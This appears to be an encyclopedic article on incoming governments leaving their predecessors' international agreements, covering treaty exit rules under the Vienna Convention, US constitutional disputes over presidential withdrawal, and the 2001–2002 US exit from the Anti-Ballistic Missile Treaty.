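# Incoming governments abandoning their predecessors' international agreements

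## What an international agreement binds, and how a state may leave it

Under international law, an agreement between states binds the state rather than the government that signed it, so it remains in force after an election or a coup brings in a new government. A new government that dislikes an inherited agreement can use whatever lawful exit exists, ask the other parties to renegotiate, or break the agreement and take the consequences. Since 2001, US presidents have left several major agreements that earlier presidents concluded, including a missile treaty with Russia, the Paris climate agreement and a nuclear deal with Iran. Most of these agreements contained a procedure for leaving, so the rule that governments inherit their predecessors' agreements protected the other parties less than one might expect.

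### Why a new government inherits old promises

A coup in Costa Rica severely tested the rule. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the army to oust the president. He then won an election by some 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919. The next government restored the old constitution and passed a law annulling every contract that Tinoco's executive had made with private persons. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in Tinoco-era banknotes, and an oil company with exploration rights over half the country. The two governments submitted the dispute to a single arbitrator, William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States. His award appears in the *Reports of International Arbitral Awards* as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923).

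Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had violated the constitution of 1871, and that Britain, which had never recognized the regime, could not rely on its acts. Taft rejected both arguments. He looked at whether Tinoco had actually governed, and the evidence was that he had. The courts sat, Congress legislated and no rival government claimed power in the country. Taft quoted the jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired."

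Britain still lost most of what it had asked for. The bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother just before they left, knowing that the money was for their personal use, and Taft awarded it only a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had since obtained on the brother's estate. The oil concession failed because it included tax exemptions, which Tinoco's own constitution required the whole Congress to approve, and only the lower chamber had voted on it. A successor government that inherits its predecessor's debts can therefore also use its predecessor's defenses. Taft's ruling concerned contracts and banknotes rather than a treaty, but Edwin Borchard, one of the authorities he relied on, wrote that the treaties of such a government generally bind the state as well.

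The basic rule for treaties is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". It is now Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If a newly elected parliament repeals the statute that put a treaty into effect at home, the other parties can therefore still demand performance.

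### The lawful exits

Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty only by a route that the treaty or the convention provides. The simplest is Article 54, which covers exit under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. According to Mulligan's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018), a report for the US Congressional Research Service, most modern agreements have a withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may leave. Many of these clauses set a notice period, the time between a party giving notice and ceasing to be bound. The party usually sends its notice to a depositary (often the UN Secretary-General), which receives and circulates such documents. Until the notice takes effect, the state remains a full party and can revoke the notice under Article 68. If the notice period is long, the final decision may therefore fall after the next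 election.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state is presumed unable to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state that leaves on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

Article 60 deals with material breach, meaning either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a two-party treaty commits such a breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, but a single party specially affected by the breach may suspend it toward the violator. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared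 the convention's text, explained these limits in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). It recorded a worry among jurists that a state might use a trivial or invented breach to escape a treaty it had come to find embarrassing. For treaties such as those on disarmament, the commission let any party suspend its own obligations toward everyone, because if one party secretly arms itself, another could not otherwise rearm in response without violating its promises to all the rest.

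Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is the hardest exit to use, though it sounds the most useful to a new government. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. The commission wanted to keep the doctrine narrow because international circumstances are always changing, and a state can easily allege that a change has made a treaty inapplicable.

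Hungary tried several of these arguments at once. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary stopped work in 1989, as communist rule was ending, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty would terminate in six days. The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), ruled by eleven votes to four that the announcement did not terminate the treaty. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and the court found no sign that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal from a long-term joint investment. Hungary also invoked "profound changes of a political nature" and the change of economic system. The court found that the political and economic conditions of 1977 were relevant to the treaty but were not an essential basis of the parties' consent to it. It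 also rejected Hungary's argument that Czechoslovakia's breach justified termination. Czechoslovakia had violated the treaty by diverting the river into a bypass canal, but only in October 1992, five months after the notice, and Hungary's own earlier violations had helped to bring the diversion about.

This is probably the closest the court has come to ruling on whether a change of regime releases a state from a treaty, and it found that the change did not. The reasoning leaves a small opening for a treaty where political conditions really were the basis of consent, as they might be in, perhaps, an alliance between governments that share an ideology. Nothing in the judgment suggests that an ordinary change of administration in a democracy would come close to meeting the test.

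Even a state with a good argument under Article 60 or 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cannot simply declare a treaty over. Article 65 requires it to notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Often no court has the power to decide the matter, which leaves the two sides disagreeing about whether the treaty still exists.

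The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. President Richard Nixon sent it to the Senate and urged approval (U.S. Senate, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1971), but the Senate has never approved it. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that many of the convention's provisions are customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Mulligan cites a federal appeals court that uses the convention as an authoritative guide to that custom, and a leading summary of US foreign relations law which warns that the text does not match American practice in every respect.

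In October 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving an optional protocol on disputes over diplomatic relations. The protocol has no withdrawal clause, and Washington took this to mean that it could leave at once. *Reengaging on Treaties and Other International Agreements (Part I)* (Just Security, 2020) observes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would have required an implied right to leave and twelve months' notice. It is less certain that customary law requires twelve months. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice treated Articles 60 to 62 of the convention as customary in many respects. On the length of notice, however, it repeated its earlier opinion that the appropriate period varies with the case and that the parties should settle it in good faith.

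### Four forms of US commitment

International law uses the word "treaty" for any binding agreement between states, but US law reserves it for one kind. The kind of agreement affects who can make a commitment and who can end it.

| Form | Who must approve it | What leaving requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Compliance with the withdrawal clause or the general rules on exit. Presidents have generally acted alone, though their power to do so is in dispute |
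| Agreement authorized or approved by Congress | Both houses, through an ordinary statute passed before or after the president concludes the agreement | The same steps abroad. At home, the statute may dictate how the agreement ends |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, on the basis of constitutional powers | The same steps abroad. At home, the president's decision |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Nothing under international law. At home, the president's decision |

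The two middle rows are both executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Presidents also conclude some executive agreements under an earlier Article II treaty, and the terms of that treaty, or of the Senate's consent to it, may then govern how those agreements end. Executive agreements are the normal form. Mulligan estimates that well over 90% of the binding agreements in US history have not been Article II treaties. The 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War was a sole executive agreement.

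Congress has occasionally forced an exit. In 1986 it overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto of an anti-apartheid law that instructed the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. Presidents have also ended agreements of this kind on their own, sometimes without objection where Congress had authorized the agreements in advance. Where Congress approved a finished agreement, as with some trade deals, scholars disagree about whether the president may end it alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report. Some who think the president may do so say that the president still cannot cancel the domestic effect of the legislation implementing it. On this view, a trade deal's tariff rates could remain in US law after the president withdrew from the deal.

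A political commitment is a promise that the governments do not intend to be legally binding. It can matter a good deal in diplomacy, and the other side may retaliate if a government drops it, but dropping it does not violate a treaty. Since a 2022 amendment, the Case-Zablocki Act has required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of significant non-binding instruments and explain the legal authority for each. Congress does not vote on them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that in every such explanation published through July 2026, the State Department relied solely on the president's own constitutional authority. The instruments included a June 2026 memorandum of understanding with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. The next president can abandon such commitments on the same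 authority.

Article II treaties are much harder to make than other international agreements, but in practice they have been little harder to leave. Over the 20th century, withdrawal by the president alone became the norm, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes, and between 2018 and 2020 the first Trump administration gave notice that it was leaving four Article II treaties. The Senate's vote shows that a commitment had broad support when the country made it, but has not so far given the Senate a veto over withdrawal.

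### Withdrawal and its neighbors

A state withdraws from an agreement by formally ending its own participation. On May 22, 2020, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members conduct unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. It left six months later, and the treaty still bound the remaining members. When one side leaves a two-party treaty, the whole treaty ends, and lawyers usually call this termination. In both cases, rights and obligations that arose before the exit survive it. Governments also threaten to withdraw as a way to bargain. The first Trump administration threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union and a trade agreement with South Korea, then dropped both plans after claiming concessions.

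Suspension pauses performance of a treaty without ending the treaty, and the parties must not obstruct the resumption of performance. Like withdrawal, suspension needs a legal ground. The International Court of Justice held, by fourteen votes to one, that Hungary acted unlawfully when it suspended its dam works in 1989 without such a ground.

A breach is a failure to do what the agreement requires. It may give the other parties a right to respond, but it does not automatically end the agreement. Czechoslovakia breached the 1977 treaty by diverting the Danube. Although both countries had by then broken the treaty, it remained in force because the court refused to accept that mutual violations could end a treaty the parties had spent years and large sums carrying out.

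A state can leave a treaty that has an end date by not renewing it, which requires no notice or legal ground. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire on February 5, 2021 unless the two countries extended it. The Trump administration had signaled in 2020 that it did not intend to extend the treaty. The Biden administration, which took office two weeks before the deadline, agreed to a five-year extension.

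A state can "unsign" a treaty that it has signed but not ratified. A signature alone does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, on international sales of conventional weapons, in 2013 and never ratified it. Trump later announced that the country was withdrawing its signature, which ended that limited duty.

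Finally, a government can stay in an agreement and stop doing its part. If the agreement is binding, ignoring a specific obligation is a breach, but a member can also stop an institution from working by withholding cooperation. The first Trump administration remained in the World Trade Organization while blocking every new appointment to its appeals body, until the body had too few members to hear a case. Canada and the European Union had to devise a substitute. Such conduct is harder to date and easier to deny than a withdrawal, so a count of formal exits will understate how often governments abandon their predecessors' agreements.

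The best-known US withdrawals since 2001 are these, with the form of each agreement and the year in which the exit took effect:

- Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: Article II treaty, 2002
- Iran nuclear deal: political commitment, 2018
- Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty: Article II treaty, 2019
- Paris Agreement on climate change: executive agreement, 2020 and again in 2026
- World Health Organization: executive agreement authorized by Congress, 2026

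## Whether a US president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress

The US Constitution allows the president to make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, but it contains no rule on who may end one. International law leaves that question to each country and requires only formal notice from someone entitled to act for the state, such as the president or the secretary of state, as Taheran explains in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023). For about a century, presidents have usually given notice without asking Congress, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this.

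### From shared decisions to presidential ones

The United States first withdrew from a treaty in 1798, when it was on the verge of war with France. Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the country, and President John Adams signed it. Adams apparently never sent France a notice, and French negotiators later denied that the law had released the United States from its obligations. Thomas Jefferson took the episode to show that only the legislature could end a treaty, while others have seen it as an exercise of Congress's power over war. Congress has not tried to end a treaty this way since.

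For most of the 19th century the executive and legislative branches acted together to end treaties, in no fixed order. In 1846 Congress authorized President James Polk to tell Britain that the United States was ending an agreement on the joint occupation of Oregon. In the 1850s the Senate alone authorized the president to end a treaty with Denmark. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln gave notice that the United States would leave an agreement on armaments on the Great Lakes. Congress approved the notice afterward, and Lincoln then revoked it. But in 1879 Rutherford Hayes vetoed a bill that would have directed him to end two articles of a treaty with China.

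Presidents first ended treaty commitments without Congress on minor matters. William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899, and Calvin Coolidge's withdrew from an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico in 1927. Between those dates, a State Department lawyer still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. In 1911 William Howard Taft notified Russia that he was ending a commercial treaty, then asked the Senate to ratify his action. The Congressional Research Service dates the wider shift to presidents acting alone to Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War. After that, presidents generally acted alone even where a treaty had no withdrawal clause.

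The legal weight of this practice is disputed. Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, accepts that presidents have ended dozens of treaties alone since 1979, but points out that Congress did not care about most of them. In one lawsuit, the two sides argued over whether US history contained more than three contested withdrawals. The record is good evidence that a president may act when Congress is silent, but much weaker evidence about what happens when Congress objects.

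### Goldwater v. Carter and Kucinich v. Bush

On December 15, 1978, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognize the People's Republic of China and, as of January 1, 1980, end its 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress had anticipated this and passed a law asking for prior consultation on any change to the treaty. Carter did not seek its consent. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in October 1979 a district court agreed that the termination needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The appeals court heard the case on November 13 and ruled for Carter on November 30.

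The Supreme Court then had about a month before the treaty was due to end. Without hearing oral argument, it set aside the appeals court's ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. The nine justices split five ways in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979):

- William Rehnquist, Warren Burger, Potter Stewart and John Paul Stevens thought the dispute a "political question", meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The Constitution had no provision on ending treaties, and different treaties might call for different procedures, so judges had no standard to apply.
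- Lewis Powell rejected that view but voted to dismiss because Congress as a body had not yet opposed Carter. If it had, Powell wrote, the court would have had a duty to decide.
- Thurgood Marshall voted to dismiss and gave no reason.
- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted full argument.
- William Brennan would have upheld the termination, because it followed from the decision to recognize Beijing and recognition belongs to the president.

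Only Brennan reached the merits, and his reasoning would not cover a treaty unrelated to recognizing a government. Six justices voted to dismiss the case, but no five agreed on a reason.

The next major suit came in June 2002, when Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty two days before the withdrawal took effect. They argued that the Constitution makes treaties, like statutes, the supreme law of the land, so a president cannot cancel a treaty alone any more than he can repeal a statute. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, that December without deciding whether they were right.

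Bates, a federal district judge, first held that the members lacked standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs to sue. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court had found that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law letting the president cancel individual spending items. Any loss of power in that case fell on all of Congress equally, and Bates saw the same kind of injury here. Neither chamber had authorized the suit, and days before it the House had voted 254 to 169 to set aside Kucinich's attempt to bring up a resolution on the subject. Bates added that members had other remedies, since Congress could refuse to fund missile defenses, block nominees or, at the extreme, impeach the president.

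His second ground was that the case raised a political question. Bates conceded that *Goldwater* had produced no binding rule, but he found the four justices' opinion persuasive. He also noted that the members had waited almost six months to sue, and that Russia might have acted on the notice in the meantime. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs chose not to appeal.

Supporters of presidential power often cite the two cases, but in neither had Congress formally opposed the withdrawal.

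### The Justice Department's claim of exclusive power

The American Law Institute is a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law. Section 313 of its *Restatement (Fourth)* of US foreign relations law (2018), relying mainly on the established practice of presidents, says that a president acting alone may withdraw the country from a treaty if the treaty or international law permits it. The *Restatement* adds that this practice does not make the power exclusive. The Senate could therefore restrict withdrawal when it consents to a treaty, and Congress could possibly do so by statute.

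In 2019, Congress placed a mild restriction on withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which some members worried the Trump administration would leave. The treaty requires six months' notice, and Section 1234 of that year's defense act required the secretaries of state and defense to inform four congressional committees at least 120 days before giving it. The administration informed Congress and gave the notice on the same day, May 22, 2020. Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, the Democratic chairmen of two House committees, called this a direct violation of the law in a letter recorded by the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action.

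If the administration had waited 120 days from May 22, its notice would have gone out in September 2020 and taken effect in March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president. Biden could have revoked the notice before it took effect. Instead, the United States left the treaty in November 2020.

The legal defense appeared that September in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The office advises the executive branch, which has historically treated its opinions as binding, though courts and Congress need not. The opinion argues that the Constitution gives all of the executive power to the president, who alone negotiates treaties and may decline to ratify one even after the Senate has consented. In this view, that power also covers carrying out treaties, which includes using a withdrawal clause, because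 the clause gives the United States a right under the treaty. Withdrawal is also an act of diplomacy, in which the country must speak with one voice. Congress has no parallel power, the opinion concludes, so it may neither forbid nor delay a withdrawal.

For the last steps of its argument, the Office of Legal Counsel relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" entered in their passports as their birthplace. The law contradicted the president's policy, and the Court held that only the president may decide which states to recognize. The office reasoned that the country must also speak with one voice when it withdraws from a treaty. It still advised the president to observe the 120 days as a courtesy where feasible.

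According to the Congressional Research Service, this was apparently the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed that the power was exclusive. Justice Department lawyers had already made the same claim internally, in 1979 and 1988 memos opposing two proposals in Congress. Neither proposal passed, so nobody tested the claim.

The historical part of the opinion is less convincing than it first looks. The office stressed that no treaty had ever stayed in force against a president's wishes, but it also reported that it knew of no earlier law that prohibited or delayed a withdrawal. If Congress had never before tried to keep the country in a treaty, the fact that presidents always got their way is weak evidence that Congress could not have stopped them.

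### The mirror principle and the replies to it

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, starts from the opposite presumption, that a power over foreign affairs should be shared if the Constitution does not assign it to either Congress or the president, because the Constitution divides such powers between them. He also argues that a treaty that has become US law has the same standing as a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. Under Koh's "mirror principle", leaving an agreement should, except in unusual circumstances, require as much approval from the legislature as joining it did. A president could therefore drop a sole executive agreement at will, but would need some legislative approval to leave an Article II treaty or an agreement that Congress had authorized.

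Koh's reply to the argument from practice is that the Supreme Court treats what presidents habitually do as evidence of the Constitution's meaning only where Congress has known about it and gone along. In 2018 no statute required presidents to tell Congress about treaty withdrawals in general, and Congress cannot go along with a withdrawal it does not know about.

One reply to Koh compares treaties with appointments. The Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary, but the president can dismiss one without its consent. Koh answers that presidents need the power of dismissal to control their own branch and see that it enforces the law, whereas a president who ends a treaty is undoing law. Defenders of presidential power also argue that treaties differ from statutes in a relevant way, because Congress can enact a statute over a veto, but no treaty can bind the country unless the president takes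 the final step of ratifying it.

More practical objections are that the country may need to leave a treaty quickly, and that presidents will sign fewer treaties if leaving is hard. Koh thinks the second point is backward, because other governments will offer more to a president whose successor cannot easily withdraw. His example was Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal while seeking a similar agreement with North Korea. Koh admits that this is a policy argument, and it cannot by itself show what the Constitution means.

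Withdrawal clauses seem to pose a bigger problem for the mirror principle. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the law professor Curtis Bradley, who observes that the Senate knows presidents claim the right to use these clauses alone and "routinely consents to treaties containing such clauses". On this view, the Senate already approved the exit when it approved the treaty, and could have attached a condition if it had wanted a second vote. Koh would ask for an unmistakable act by which Congress accepted the practice, rather than silence.

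The principle is also hard to apply where Congress never voted. Koh extends it to the Paris Agreement on the ground that Congress knew of and supported climate diplomacy in general. He extends it even to the Iran deal, a political commitment, because presidents carried out the deal with trade powers that Congress had delegated. If approval can be inferred from such background, it is hard to say how much approval a president would need to leave an agreement.

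### Courts that required parliament's approval

Two foreign courts have reached results like the one Koh wants. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. A High Court ruled in *Democratic Alliance v. Minister of International Relations and Cooperation* (2017) that the government could not withdraw alone. South Africa's constitution expressly gives parliament the power to bind the country to such a treaty, and the judges reasoned that a power to do something includes the power to undo it. The government complied by revoking its notice.

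Britain's Supreme Court held in *Miller* (2017) that ministers needed parliament's authority before giving notice to leave the European Union. A 1972 statute had made EU law part of British law, and leaving would remove rights that people held under it. As Koh recounts the judgment, ministers could not cancel that source of domestic law on their own, so they could not start the withdrawal process that would cancel it. Parliament passed the necessary act within weeks, and the country left. Requiring a legislative vote makes an exit slower and more public but does not necessarily prevent it.

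Neither ruling's reasoning transfers fully to the United States. The South African judges could rely on a constitution that names parliament, whereas the US Constitution gives the president and Senate joint power to make treaties. *Miller* depended on the effect of EU law inside Britain, so its reasoning would apply best to US agreements that Congress has written extensively into domestic statutes. Koh suggests membership in the World Trade Organization as an example. The reasoning would apply poorly to an arms control treaty that binds only the government.

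### The NATO statute

In January 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Trump had discussed leaving NATO, the military alliance founded by the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949. Three days later, according to *Leaving the Twilight Zone* (Broeg 2020), eight senators from both parties introduced a resolution to stop a president from doing so alone. Nearly the same wording became law in December 2023, as section 1250A of the 2024 defense act.

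The section forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It bars the use of federal money for an unauthorized withdrawal. The president must also consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them at least 180 days before acting. The Congressional Research Service calls the section the first and so far only statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. As of February 2026, the Justice Department had not withdrawn its 2020 opinion, under which the section would be unconstitutional.

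The North Atlantic Treaty itself sets few conditions for withdrawal. Any member may leave one year after giving notice to the US government, the treaty's depositary. If a president gave that notice in defiance of section 1250A, a court would have to consider three issues.

The statute makes the political question doctrine much less of an obstacle than it was in 1979. Congress has now taken a formal stand, as Powell required. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), an earlier round of the passport case, the Supreme Court also refused to treat a clash between a president and a statute as a political question, because judges routinely decide whether statutes are constitutional. The government could answer that the four justices in *Goldwater* were especially reluctant to rule on a promise to defend an ally by force, and that NATO rests on such a promise.

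Finding a plaintiff with standing to sue may be harder. Individual members of Congress would probably fail, as they did in 2002. The House or Senate as a body would have a stronger claim to standing, since an unlawful withdrawal would nullify its vote on whether the country should leave. An early Senate version of section 1250A included a process for authorizing such a suit, but negotiators left it out of the final text. Either chamber could still vote to sue, though the president's party might control both. A private plaintiff who lost a benefit under a NATO-related US law might also be able to show an injury. The Congressional Research Service mentions laws that ease certain sales involving NATO countries and provide visas for NATO staff.

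**The merits.** Judges would probably begin with Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about President Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has been silent, the act falls in a "zone of twilight" where the answer depends on circumstances.
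3. If Congress has forbidden the act, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The act is lawful only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

Nevitt and Patel argue in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) that most treaty withdrawals belong in the second category of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* framework, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Section 1250A of the 2024 defense authorization act, which restricts withdrawal from NATO, would put a unilateral withdrawal from that treaty in the third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress and rarely wins in court. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the 2015 passport ruling, was apparently the first time the Supreme Court upheld a president in the third category.

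That ruling is therefore the president's best precedent, but it is a narrow one. The court declined to endorse a general exclusive power over diplomacy. It also relied on Congress having no constitutional power to open diplomatic relations, whereas the Senate plainly has a part in treaties. In the president's favor, the court gave little weight in 2015 to past episodes in which presidents had chosen to cooperate with Congress, and most 19th-century treaty exits could be read as episodes of that kind. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it also counted the removal of officers whom the president has appointed among the president's exclusive powers, although the Senate has to confirm many of them. This lends some support to the analogy between dismissing officials and ending treaties. On balance, Congress seems to have the better argument, but this judgment is tentative because no ruling directly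 addresses the question.

Winning in court might achieve little. A judge could declare the withdrawal void but would be very unlikely to order a president to send troops to defend an ally, and an alliance is worth little if its strongest member will not fight. Even if Congress lost, it would keep some influence, because existing NATO-related statutes would remain in force and Congress could pass more. After Carter ended the treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for selling Taiwan the arms it needs for self-defense.

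### Rejoining without a new vote

If a president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress, a later president may want to rejoin it the same way. Few treaties today could win 67 votes in the Senate, so rejoining would rarely be possible if it required a new vote. Galbraith (2020) argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that it usually does not, because withdrawal ends the country's membership but does not repeal the Senate resolution that originally authorized the president to join, and a successor can still use that authorization.

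The argument that a later president can rejoin a treaty on the Senate's original consent fails if the Senate's resolution rules out rejoining. The president must also respect any conditions the Senate attached to that consent. In a post for Lawfare, Galbraith applied the argument to the Open Skies Treaty, to which the Senate had consented in 1993, and proposed that the Biden administration could rely on that vote to rejoin. The administration did not rejoin, so the theory was not tested.

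The question could matter again because the second Trump administration announced in January 2026 that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention. Nevitt and Patel describe three ways the US could rejoin, which Galbraith has identified: a new Senate vote, a different domestic procedure such as an executive agreement, or reliance on the Senate's unanimous vote of 1992. They think the last is the most likely and the easiest to defend legally, since the 1992 resolution did not limit the Senate's consent to a single unbroken membership.

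An obvious objection is that senators who voted decades ago should not be able to commit the country against the present Senate's wishes. But old statutes also bind until Congress repeals them, and Congress could pass a law canceling the earlier consent. Without enough votes to override a veto, it would have to do so before a president who wanted to rejoin took office. The idea that the original consent survives withdrawal is also in some tension with the mirror principle. If leaving had required a Senate vote, that vote would presumably have ended the original consent, and rejoining would require new consent.

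Nevitt and Patel worry instead that other countries cannot plan around a member that leaves and returns with each change of administration. Easy re-entry allows a withdrawal to be reversed sooner, but it may also make the next president to withdraw take the decision less seriously. Re-entry is also possible only if the other members have kept the treaty going. When a president ends a two-party treaty, as Carter did with Taiwan, a successor cannot rejoin it and would have to negotiate a new one and win the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

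## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001–2002

On December 13, 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had restricted American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles since 1972. The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002. Bush followed the treaty's exit procedure, Russia accepted his right to do so, and the two governments signed a new arms treaty before the old one lapsed. The withdrawal seemed to do almost no harm at the time, but whether it did depends mostly on why Russia developed the weapons it unveiled 16 years later.

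### Why two rivals limited their defenses

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It covered interceptor missiles, launchers and radars meant to stop long-range ballistic missiles in flight. Article I prohibited each country from defending its whole territory this way, or from laying the groundwork to do so. Article III allowed each country two local defenses, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans briefly ran one in North Dakota and shut it down in 1976.

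To prevent evasion of these limits, other articles barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and from stationing their systems abroad or giving them to allies. Defenses against shorter-range missiles remained legal.

By limiting missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to reduce the pressure to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. Under deterrence, neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Suppose that 200 of a country's missiles would survive a surprise attack. If the attacker could shoot down only 20 of them, the threat of retaliation would stand, but if it could shoot down 190, the threat would be much weaker. The country would then want many more missiles or some way past the defense. Its rival would see the buildup and respond with more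 missiles and interceptors of its own. In a crisis, a government that expected its retaliation to fail would also have a reason to fire first.

In the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business*, Strobe Talbott, deputy secretary of state under President Bill Clinton, describes how an earlier Soviet defense system contributed to the arms race. In the 1960s the Soviets built a system that they said was for shooting down bombers. The Americans suspected that it would also work against missiles, so they developed missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target. The Soviets eventually did the same. Each side then had more reason to fear a first strike, because one missile could now destroy several of the enemy's.

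### From Clinton's amendments to Bush's exit

Pressure to change the treaty began before Bush took office. In July 1998 a commission appointed by Congress and chaired by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that hostile states could have missiles able to reach the United States sooner than intelligence agencies expected. Six weeks later North Korea fired a multistage rocket in a failed attempt to launch a satellite. In March 1999 the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make it national policy to deploy a missile defense of US territory, which Article I of the treaty prohibited, as soon as the technology allowed.

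Clinton wanted to save the treaty by amending it to permit a limited defense against countries such as North Korea. He offered Russia the amendments together with a new treaty, START III, that would make deeper cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. He put the case to President Vladimir Putin over dinner in the Kremlin in June 2000, five months before the US election. According to *Clinton-Putin One-on-Ones* (2000), the American notes of the meeting, Putin worried that a president from the other party would want to look tougher. Clinton answered that new presidents often reverse domestic policies but almost never foreign ones. He argued that if the deal was already done, Bush would practically have to offer Russia something better to change it.

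Putin turned the offer down. Graham (2000), a former US arms control negotiator, also opposed it, arguing in the *New York Times* that Putin would do the United States a service by refusing because Americans had not yet settled their own debate on missile defense. Talbott concludes that Putin hoped to do better with the next president and "did worse". Kuchins, in *Explaining Mr. Putin*, doubts that Putin seriously expected better terms from Bush. Kuchins thinks it more likely that Putin, as a new and inexperienced leader, saw no political gain at home in compromising with Washington soon after the Kosovo war.

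It is hard to know whether the deal would have survived. The existing treaty had about as strong a legal basis as a US commitment can have, with Senate approval and the support of six presidents. Bush withdrew from it anyway, so Clinton's general prediction was wrong. But an amended treaty would have allowed the first defenses that Bush later built, so he would have had less reason to withdraw.

Bush explained his view of the treaty when he first met Putin, in Slovenia in June 2001. According to the White House transcript *Restricted Meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin* (2001), released in 2025, Putin asked what exactly the treaty prevented the United States from doing and suggested that specialists look into it. Bush replied that the treaty "codifies hostility, not stability". Putin was asking about particular tests, which amendments might have allowed, while Bush objected to basing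 relations on a mutual threat of destruction.

Bush offered Putin two options in a call on November 8, according to the White House's *Telcon with President Putin of Russia* (2001). If Russia agreed to unrestricted American testing, the United States would share information and stay in the treaty "for a period of time". Otherwise, Bush would give notice of withdrawal and begin testing when the six-month notice period ended. Putin said he would think about it, and that the existing treaty should allow the flexibility Washington needed. They met in Washington and at Bush's Texas ranch the following week but did not settle the matter.

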